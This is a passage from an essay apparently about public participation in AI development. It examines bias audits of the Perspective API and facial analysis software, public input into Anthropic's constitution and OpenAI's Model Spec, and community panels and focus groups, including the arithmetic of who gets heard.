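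Speakers of African American English were affected by a different fault. *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2019) describes research led from the University of Washington on two widely used sets of tweets, more than 100,000 in all. The people who labelled the tweets had often marked phrases that are ordinary in African American English as offensive, and models trained on those labels did the same, as did Perspective. Adding Wikipedia sentences about black people would not have fixed this, because the labels themselves were wrong, whereas the fault with "gay" came from a lopsided sample with correct labels.

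The researchers also tried a remedy, which was to tell a new set of labellers that African Americans had written the tweets. These labellers were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive. Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, welcomed the research and told Fortune that Jigsaw was working with the researchers. He did not say where Jigsaw's own labellers came from or whether the company would adopt the remedy.

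BPSN AUC would not have revealed this fault either. According to Jigsaw's slides for a 2019 talk, published by Data Council, the groups in its measurements are those a text mentions, not those its author belongs to. A tweet in African American English about the weather mentions no group. The measurements were of little use for the second complaint because Jigsaw had designed them to address the first.

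A later Jigsaw study, listed on Perspective's website, found that raters' identities make a statistically significant difference to how they label comments about identity. It also compared models trained on labels from different groups of raters. Studying raters in this way comes closer to letting affected people define toxicity than collecting their sentences did.

Listening to them would have meant raising some toxicity scores as well as lowering others, though. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed before were more likely than others to flag a random online comment as toxic. A gay user could reasonably want Perspective to give "I am a gay man" a low score and to catch more of the abuse that follows it.

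Some of these faults lasted. *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) still found significant racial and gender discrepancies in the API's performance. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues) found that the API rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers users no help in moving to another service. The notice does not mention bias, and there is no sign that nine years of complaints influenced the decision.

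By then Perspective affected far more than newspaper comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it as a baseline for their own systems in 83 papers, to evaluate large language models in 61, to measure online discussion in 50, and to filter training text for such models in 29. The other 18 papers were critiques.

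Using Perspective to filter training data spreads its errors to people who never posted a comment. If Perspective wrongly scores a passage in African American English as toxic, the developer drops it, and the language model learns less about how speakers of that dialect write. A developer who then tests the finished model with Perspective will not discover the gap, and neither will the speakers, who have no rejected comment to complain about.

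Hartmann and colleagues also found that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a log of the changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Some of these changes may have been repairs that critics had asked for. Without a log, though, critics could not tell which of their complaints Jigsaw had acted on, and researchers who compared scores from different years were comparing results from different versions of the model.

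Hartmann and colleagues also report abuse that was scored too low. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who its labellers were or what instructions they followed, so outsiders could measure such gaps but not explain them. The researchers want the developers of any successor to define toxicity with the communities it affects, and to publish audit findings and the changes made in response.

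Jigsaw published its own failures, training data and model cards, which few commercial developers did. The survey was possible largely because of this openness, and it warns that the volume of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than tools outsiders cannot inspect.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Perspective's repair had no comparison group, and Jigsaw's own staff made the clearest measurements of it. An audit of facial analysis software provides better evidence on both points.

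Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Their audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), used pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

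Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They retested the three companies named in the first audit and added Amazon and Kairos. The original three had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. None of these rates had been above 34.7% in the first audit, so all three must have fallen to 17% or lower.

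| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft, Megvii | Yes | 17% or less | Down by 5.72 to 8.3 points |
| Kairos | No | 22.50% | 6.60% |
| Amazon | No | 31.37% | 8.66% |

Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66%, but its rate for darker-skinned women was more than three times as high. As in the earlier arithmetic, the average hid the group the system was failing.

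This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the Perspective case. Outsiders tested the software on the same photographs before and after the audit was published, and the largest improvement was for the group that the audit had singled out. Companies that the audit had not named still had the problem. A routine update could have produced some improvement, but it would be an odd coincidence for three companies to make their biggest gains for that group within months of reading about the problem.

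However, the comparison is incomplete because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round. Their improvement therefore can't be subtracted from that of the named companies, as it could with the two sowing apps. Both may have improved a good deal from a worse start. The selection of companies for the first audit may also have favored firms that were readier to respond. And the gap was not always large. A named company at the 17% limit would have been only 5.5 percentage points better than Kairos.

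It is also unclear whether the audit taught the companies or embarrassed them. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in *Gender Shades*, could have read it as easily as IBM and run the same kind of test on their own software. If information about the general problem had been enough, they should have improved too. Their high error rates suggest that being named mattered. A named company received both a measurement of its own product, which is advice, and bad publicity, which is pressure, and the comparison cannot distinguish their effects. It does show that the audit changed something, and most cases of advice lack such evidence.

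People may not want even an accurate classifier used on them. The audit measured errors and the companies responded by reducing them, which left open whether anyone should sell software that guesses gender from a face. Two of the named companies later withdrew from part of the business. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire features that infer traits such as gender and age. By then many others had joined the campaign against the technology, so these decisions are much harder to trace to the audit than the new versions released in 2018. Amazon was still selling its facial analysis service, Rekognition, in August 2026, according to the price list that Hartmann and colleagues cite.

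### Are American critics a periphery?

A librarian in Vermont and a graduate student at MIT seem to have been in a different position from the sepoys of 1857. Both lived in the same country as most of the companies they criticised, wrote in the same language and could reach national media. If the periphery means the formerly colonised world, neither case is reverse tutelage.

The definition used here depends on who could make a decision and who had to live with it. West qualifies because software that she had no part in designing had ranked her state's commenters as the worst in the country, and she could neither change a score nor appeal against one. Buolamwini qualifies because the software failed on her own face. Megvii, one of the companies that improved, gives a further reason not to decide the matter by geography, since the developer was in China and the critics were in the United States.

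The test is harder to apply to some of the others. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, their co-authors included Gebru, who had a Google address, and Deborah Raji, who later led the follow-up audit. An auditor who also writes papers with a developer's staff has more say than an ordinary user. These connections don't make the findings less reliable, and they probably helped the findings get a hearing. But they do mean that affected people reached developers through a small group with unusual skills and connections, much as happened in AIDS research.

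Jigsaw answered the American press within days in 2017, but Google did not answer questions from the Berlin-based AlgorithmWatch in 2020. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, and a company may ignore a journalist for many reasons. The kind of fault also matters, since a score of 0.87 for "I am a gay black woman" makes a headline that any English reader understands, while a score of 0.10 for a Hindi insult looks like an ordinary low score to anyone who doesn't know Hindi.

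## Public input on the rules a model follows

The critics of Perspective and facial analysis software had to wait until a company released something they could test. Members of the public can also advise a developer on the written rules it uses to train a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its rules a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rules the Model Spec. Each company has asked about a thousand people how its models should behave and published an account of what it did with the answers.

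Before survey answers can change a model, people have to condense thousands of them into a few sentences and then train the model to follow those sentences. The public takes part in only some steps of this process.

| Step | What the public does | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | Agrees to take part | Which countries to sample and whom to screen out |
| Collect | Writes statements, votes, or ranks a model's responses | The question, the examples and often the options |
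| Merge | Nothing | What to drop or reword, and how much agreement a rule needs |
| Train or revise | Nothing | Whether to use the result, and how |
| Test | May compare responses for pay | Which tests to run and what counts as success |
| Release | Nothing | Which rules go into the product |

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into technology. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools did not track. The team screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

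Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The team wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one, which reduced repetition and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

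The team then removed duplicates and statements it judged unintelligible, hateful or irrelevant, leaving 275. It counted a statement as irrelevant if training on a constitution could not put it into effect. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Anthropic could have read that statement as advice about what the product should do, but the exercise was not set up to take such advice.

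To choose among the 275, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and in this case it found two. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose that one group has 900 members, of whom 95% agree with a statement, and the other has 100 members, of whom 40% agree. In a simple vote the statement would win with 89.5% support. Its group-aware score is

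0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38,

which is far below the 0.723 that a statement needed to get in.

The team set that threshold to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, not by deciding how much agreement a rule ought to have. They had counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95, partly because a text of similar length was more likely to work with the existing training method. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would have scored 0.72 and just missed. If Anthropic's staff had written a longer constitution, the new one would have included more of the public's ideas.

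The score protects a small group from rules it dislikes, but it does not help the group get a rule adopted when other people care little about it. If everyone in the group of 100 wanted a statement and only half of the 900 agreed, the statement would score 0.5 and fail. The groups are also made up of people who vote alike, and they may not match any group that a model treats badly. If deaf participants were spread across both groups, the score would not have protected them as deaf people.

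Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several researchers did the merging independently and settled their differences by discussion. They tried to change the wording as little as possible.

About half of the concepts in the public's version were already in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and more of its principles described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. It also included a principle favouring the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's text opposed discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility.

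### What the public's constitution did to a model

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model drafts responses, then criticises and rewrites them using the principles. Next, a model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a given principle, so the phrase "Choose the response that" is an instruction to this model. Its choices are used to train another model to score responses, and the scores serve as rewards in further training.

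Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. They used the same data, settings, number of training steps and random seed for both, so that only the constitutions differed.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of academic subjects (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
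| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The two models were about equally capable. Elo, a rating system best known from chess, turns the results of head-to-head comparisons into points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53,

or about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent on harmlessness, though this difference was just statistically significant. The public's constitution may have had a small cost.

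The team also tested both models for social bias, using questions that give too little information to answer, to see whether the models would fill the gap with a stereotype. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and nationality. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principle about accessibility.

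This is better evidence that advice changed a model than the *Gender Shades* audit, where nobody had tested the comparison companies at the start. It still doesn't show that the public's authorship caused the change. The team trained only one model on each constitution, and any new set of 95 sensible ideas might have reduced bias. A third model, trained on principles from another source, would have helped settle this, as Jigsaw's control model did for Perspective.

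The two models also behaved differently on contentious subjects. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. On political questions, though, the public's model was more likely to refuse to give an opinion, in keeping with the participants' request for an impartial model. As a result, its answers to opinion polls matched those of Americans less closely, by two to three percentage points at every political position from very conservative to very liberal.

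### What reached Claude

The model trained on the public's constitution was an experiment, but Anthropic also added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to the constitution used in its product. It reported the addition in the model card for the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, and attributed it to the research on Collective Constitutional AI.

On the scale of influence used here, this counts as a change before release. A reason documented at the time of the decision supports that rating, and the principle matches a distinctive feature of the public's text. But Anthropic took only one principle from a constitution containing 95 ideas, about half of them new to the company, and the participants did not choose which one. Respect for disabled people was also easy for a company to accept. Adopting the public's stronger preference for objectivity would have meant deciding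 how Claude should handle disputed subjects, where any answer displeases some people.

The principle about disability came from a vote of the general population, so it is also unclear who taught Anthropic this lesson. The principle may reflect the sympathy of people without disabilities more than the experience of people with them.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution in continuous prose. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The change from a list to prose makes the public's contribution harder to trace. A reader could check a list for a line about disability rights, but may not be able to tell whether a general passage about fairness came from the 2023 vote.

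### OpenAI's survey of 2025

According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company revised its Model Spec that February partly in response to outside feedback, which included pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise, published that August, which surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

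Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests that a user might make on a contested subject, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. They did not read the Model Spec, but they rated criteria for a good response and could write their own. Ranking responses can reveal disagreements that voting on general principles would miss, because people can agree that a model should be "objective" and then disagree about every actual answer. Huang and colleagues had named the lack of specific examples as a weakness of their own experiment. The disadvantage of OpenAI's method is that the company chose the requests and generated the responses, so a participant who thought the Spec neglected a subject had no obvious way to raise it.

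OpenAI then checked whether the participants agreed with the Spec, which they had not seen. It gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses according to the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

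The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, a random ranking of four responses would match a participant's on three of the six pairs on average, while a score of 80% would mean matching on nearly five. The ranker had also been trained earlier on data about human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

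OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher saw things the automated method missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI hopes to consult many more than a thousand people, and a researcher cannot read the reasons of a million.

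In an internal review, staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product changes already under way. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications of existing principles and changes of principle. It warned that proposals about rules high in the Spec's order of authority were less likely to succeed. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one adopted change and the reasons for two that OpenAI did not adopt.

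| What participants favoured | Outcome | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused for now | Someone could target individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safe release needed more research and product work |

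The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and explicitly covers any topic, politician or party. The Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October contains the new wording almost exactly. That version still restricts erotica to certain contexts, such as medical or historical ones.

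OpenAI announced the change in August, said where it came from, and made it two months later in nearly the same words. Few of the cases described so far have such a precisely documented reason. However, the change was only a clarification. OpenAI learned from the public that a sentence was unclear, which is useful to know, but it left the underlying principle as it was.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also highlights the two requests that OpenAI declined, and describes them as showing a tension between public input and safety concerns that people may not fully consider in a brief ranking exercise. OpenAI had a good reason to decline the request about tailored political content. A participant who ranks responses to a single request is thinking about what one user should get. The example doesn't show the people at risk, who are the voters who would receive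 thousands of messages, each written to exploit a particular reader's fears.

But OpenAI had only the participants' first reactions, and its staff weighed the danger for them. The company could have explained the danger to the same participants and let them rank the responses again. They might have agreed with the company, which would have given its refusal more authority, or they might have suggested a limit that nobody at the company had thought of.

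According to OwnYourAI, the request for erotica matched a position that OpenAI already intended to reach. If the company ever allows erotica more widely, the change will therefore be weak evidence that the survey influenced it.

The political clarification counts as a repair after release because the Spec already governed models in use. OpenAI did not make the other two requested changes, but it replied with reasons that people can dispute, which is more than AlgorithmWatch got from Google.

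### The rewrite of October 2026

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

The rule against manipulating people's political views probably survived in some form. It was at the top of the order of authority in 2025, and Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions, found that order fundamentally the same, the firmest limits unchanged, and the philosophy and practice similar. But he also found many small changes of wording, so the sentence that the survey helped to produce may have changed. Clarifications of a few words are easily lost in editing. OpenAI does at least publish dated versions and a list of changes, so outsiders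 can trace a sentence, which Perspective's users could never do.

Whether a change survives in the text matters, but so does whether models follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Huang and colleagues trained models and measured their behavior, but for the political clarification, the documented change is to a rule. Models might already have been following the clearer version, or might still not follow it.

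The rewrite gave the public no new authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within what developers allow. Survey participants have no place in this order. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had presented collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. That is an ambitious aim for a survey whose results the company may decline, a form of participation that Arnstein's ladder classes as consultation.

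With the new version, OpenAI also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. An open invitation lets people choose the subject, which the 2025 survey did not. It also tends to attract people who already follow the matter closely. Mowshowitz, for example, objected that OpenAI had treated "love humanity" and "be curious" as questions of style and cut them back. He would have given them more prominence, and he may well be right, but few ChatGPT users will ever compare two versions of the Spec.

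### Discussion, and a wider map

Participants in both companies' exercises mostly made their judgments alone, while Meta's Community Forums put more weight on discussion. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how AI chatbots should behave. The participants read background material, talked in small groups online, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after.

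Discussion could have helped with an issue like tailored political content, where people need to think beyond their own conversation. But the two surveys measure only how participants' opinions changed. Finding out whether Meta learned anything would require comparing its chatbot rules before and after the forum.

The Collective Intelligence Project later started Global Dialogues, a recurring survey that asks about a thousand people in more than 60 countries what they hope and fear from AI. It publishes the answers for anyone to use. Developers who use them did not choose the questions, which removes one of the main objections to company surveys. But these developers have not promised to act on the answers, whereas a company that surveys people about its own rules at least creates an expectation that the rules might change.

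### Who is missing from the average

Even a well-run survey leaves people out. Anthropic's team excluded people who had never come across generative AI, at a time when 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, according to a poll that Huang and colleagues cite. OpenAI required participants to be able to read English. These conditions are sensible for getting usable answers, but they exclude many people who are affected by AI without using it.

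Small groups are easily missed even when nobody excludes them. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published the criteria that OpenAI's participants had written and rated, covering 986 requests. On average, about 17 people considered each request. If a group makes up 5% of the participants and requests are assigned at random, the chance that none of its members sees a given request is

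0.95^17 ≈ 0.42.

Even with a thousand participants, there would be an 84% chance that nobody from a group making up 1% of them had a say on a given request.

Hitzig and colleagues, who include members of the team behind the 2025 survey, released two versions of their data to account for disagreement. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, with about 15 for each request, while the core version keeps at most four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. To score a response with the full version, they multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 out of 10 gets a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10.

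The core version gives less room to unusual views, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the response to include the Islamic context in which people there practise it, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version omits the point about Islam and keeps a suggestion to use simple analogies. The people who rated these criteria read English, so they were unlikely to include villagers from Senegal, where the official language is French.

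In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues found that the criteria predicted participants' combined preferences fairly well but individual preferences only weakly. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, and asked them to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. When the criteria scored one response higher than another, an individual participant preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the participants' combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

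### A sample or a spokesperson

Defenders of these surveys can reply that not sampling the public is worse, because a company then hears from whoever has the time, confidence and connections to reach it, as the AIDS researchers did. A random sample gives a cleaner the same chance of being asked as a campaigner, and on Polis their votes count equally.

Huang and colleagues support this reply with an argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He reasons that people will never agree on the true moral theory, so developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, reached by a process that gives no one an arbitrary advantage. People may accept a rule they voted against if they think the vote was fair. This is a strong argument for sampling, but it applies to the whole process, and in both companies' exercises people had an equal say only in the voting, after which the staff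 decided everything. Huang and colleagues also concede that their method does not cover decisions about how a company is run, and that it could distract people from those decisions.

Whether a developer should consult a broad sample of people or a spokesperson depends on what it wants to know. How blunt a chatbot should be, or whether it should volunteer opinions on politics, is largely a matter of preference. No group has special knowledge of the answer, so a broad sample is the fairest way to find it. The number of people consulted matters much less when the developer needs to know about a fault.

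A survey can go badly wrong if a developer mistakes the second sort of question for the first. Suppose the London company asked a thousand maize farmers around the world whether its app should tell people to sow after the first heavy rain. Most would have good reason to say yes, and they would outvote the two or three from the dry valley.

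## Workshops, panels and co-design

Instead of surveying a thousand farmers, the London company could invite four growers from the dry valley to read its sowing rule before anyone writes the code. In panels, workshops and co-design, a few people who are likely to know something useful get hours to explain it. The organisers still choose the people and usually write up the results.

### Panels that review a draft

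The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington developed the Diverse Voices method in 2015 for papers that advise lawmakers on new technology. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Diverse Voices Guide*, the panels begin once a draft exists and finish before policymakers see the final version. The method works as follows:

1. The organisers find a polished draft whose author is willing to change it.
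2. They choose at least three groups whom the technology could seriously affect and who are unlikely to have a voice in policymaking.
3. They recruit a separate panel of three to six people for each group. At least one must belong to the group, and the others may be relatives or people who work with it.
4. The panellists get the draft at least two weeks ahead and then meet for 90 minutes. They spend about an hour on the text, discussing, for example, what mistakes a policymaker might make because of its wording.
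5. Two facilitators sort the comments into themes, match them to passages in the draft and send the author a memo.
6. The author decides what to change, and the panellists see any revised version before publication.

The first trial used a paper on augmented reality, which lays digital information over what a person perceives. The draft defined the technology as adding to the user's senses. A panel on disability, which included a blind developer of assistive technology, objected that a headset describing a room aloud replaces a sense for a blind person. The definition could have legal consequences. Lawmakers who regard the headset as a luxury may order it to switch off in public toilets to protect privacy, and a blind user could not find the way out. Disability law may protect the headset if lawmakers recognise it as a substitute for sight. The authors changed the definition to cover both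 uses.

They also took an example from a panel on imprisonment, which suggested using the technology to bring classes into prisons. Ryan Calo, the lead author, said the draft was going to use the training of Stanford quarterbacks, and that the panels supplied "much more powerful examples". The women's panel thought hands-free directions could make women feel more secure in public, whereas the authors and facilitators had expected women to feel watched. The revised paper included both possibilities.

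Calo's account is good evidence that the panels caused these changes, especially the new definition, which matches an unusual detail of the advice. But he and his co-authors were colleagues of the people who ran the panels, so they were probably receptive.

The second trial used a paper by an outsider, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina. The paper was a guide for governments that want to encourage automated driving, and its suggestions included raising fuel taxes and enforcing emissions rules on older cars. A panel on extreme poverty found these strategies punitive. One panellist said she could not take a toddler and a baby grocery shopping by bus, and that under such rules she would drive without registration or insurance.

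Smith agreed that his proposals could hurt some very poor people in the near term, but he left the paper unchanged because he thought driving was too cheap for the costs it imposes. The organisers had no revised version to send out, so they did not contact the panellists again. Although Smith had given the facilitators a considered answer, the panellists received no reply, which counts as the lowest degree of influence.

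A committee in Washington State later asked for panels on its principles for the use of technology in courts. As a result, it added two principles, one on human contact and one on access for people who speak other languages. The method lets people be heard, but its effect depends heavily on whether the author wanted the criticism.

Small panels also miss things. Suppose that 30% of a group would notice a particular fault in a draft. The chance that at least one of three panellists notices it is

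1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66,

and with six panellists it rises to 0.88. If only 5% of the group would notice the fault, a panel of three finds it just 14% of the time. After the augmented reality paper came out, the game Pokémon Go sent players to unfamiliar places, sometimes at night, holding up their phones. Calo noted that many young men of colour were uncomfortable playing it, a problem that neither the authors nor the panels had anticipated. He suggested always including a panel on race.

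In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large AI companies, also used this method, holding three panels in Seattle on its draft report about how developers should document machine-learning systems. The panels involved outsiders in writing industry guidance, but not in decisions about any particular product.

### The Seattle campaigners' toolkit

A 2017 Seattle law requires the city to list its surveillance technologies and invite public comment on them. Researchers found that city staff considered none of the listed technologies algorithmic, although several used machine learning, for example to recognise faces. In January 2019 the researchers proposed a toolkit to help policymakers identify algorithmic systems.

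Three civil rights organisations then changed the plan: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, the Council on American-Islamic Relations of Washington, and Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Young and colleagues, 2019) records, with dates, what each round of meetings changed.

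| Date in 2019 | What participants wanted | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| February | A part in the whole project, as well as panels near the end | They involved the partners throughout |
| June | Support for their own organising | They wrote for campaigners instead of policymakers |
| July | Less technical material | They moved from machine-learning concepts to how people use a system |
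| August | Fewer barriers to using the toolkit | They shortened it and focused it more on harm |

This is better evidence than a general acknowledgement of "community input", because anyone can compare each request with the change that followed. The June change matters most because the partners redefined whom the toolkit was for. Delgado and colleagues rarely found participants with that much influence over a project's purpose. But the ACLU also helped pay for the Seattle project, and researchers have more reason to listen to campaigners who fund them.

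The partners also influenced the questions. Some of the researchers' drafts exposed conflicts that no official could resolve, such as whether to make surveillance more accurate or to have less of it. The partners preferred tough questions that an official could answer. One such question in the finished questionnaire is what evidence of a system's accuracy exists apart from the manufacturer's claims.

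The 2019 version of the toolkit included an online demonstration of how face recognition performs on different skin tones. Katell and colleagues worried that it would imply the goal was accurate face recognition, although some campaigners objected to the technology even if it worked perfectly. The toolkit in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) consists of a flowchart, a questionnaire, a worksheet and a map of terms, without the demonstration. In *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, Katell et al. (2020) argue more generally that describing a harm as bias makes better data look like the solution and can hide the question of whether to use the technology.

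The ACLU published the toolkit in May 2020, and the team tried it out with a wider group of campaigners a month later. Two who were working on state legislation said it would inform their work. This is encouraging, but they were speaking to the toolkit's makers at the end of a one-hour meeting. In a survey of nine earlier participants, described in the UW eScience Institute's *Findings Usability Research on the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit*, only leaders of civil rights organisations had an advanced understanding of automated decision systems. The partners who shaped the toolkit may therefore have known more than many of the people it was meant to help.

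The campaigners came close to sharing in decisions about the toolkit, but they gained no share in decisions about Seattle's surveillance. Krafft and colleagues report no city decision that the toolkit changed. The campaigners had taught a group of university researchers, while the city and its suppliers still controlled the technology.

### Google's South Asian focus groups

Google researchers used similar methods to study text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups. Between them, participants suggested prompts, which the researchers used to build a set of 120. The researchers ran each prompt through two of four models: Google's Imagen and Parti, OpenAI's DALL-E, and Stable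 Diffusion.

Participants found faults that an outsider could easily have missed. A prompt for Heer Ranjha, a love story from rural Punjab, produced an image of a lone man dressed like a monarch. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text, although the day commemorates people who died campaigning for Bengali. A Pakistani participant had hoped to see the old markets and woodwork of Peshawar but got a dusty street with a few rickshaws. A Dalit academic from India, whose community has historically been at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, saw Dalit life shown as dirt and hardship, without its songs or celebrations.

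Participants noticed different things depending on their caste and nationality. Only those from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes of Dalits in depth. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis pointed out more forcefully than the Indian groups how often "South Asian" came out looking Indian. This supports the modest version of standpoint theory, and it means a company consulting "South Asians" could still miss a great deal. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who had to speak English and included 17 academics, may have been largely urban and upper-class.

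The participants wanted different things. One asked whether a model that could imitate Picasso could also imitate Warli, a style of Indian folk painting. Others wanted communities to control how they were represented. One feared that easy imitation of kalamkari, a traditional style of decorated textile, would push its makers further into obscurity, and another wondered whether it might be better to opt out of AI altogether. Adding more folk art to the training data would satisfy the participant who asked about Warli but alarm the one who worried about kalamkari makers.

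Google's researchers paid the participants, published the faults and recommended that developers build tests with communities. They did not report a change to any model. They called the study "community-centered rather than participatory", partly because they had chosen which images to show. The participants had clearly taught Google's researchers something, but it is not known whether the people who built Imagen or Parti acted on it. Image models have improved so much since then that a better picture of Peshawar today would not show whether they did.

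The effect on research methods is easier to see. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), Qadri and other colleagues let workshop participants write and refine the prompts. Participants also commented on images individually before discussing them as a group, which gave them time to form their own views. Other researchers are developing ways for communities to judge such models, in papers such as *Back to the Communities* (2025) and *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). The second paper cites the 2023 study. Both appeared more than two years after the focus groups, so the problem evidently still needs work.

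### Blind testers and the missing faces

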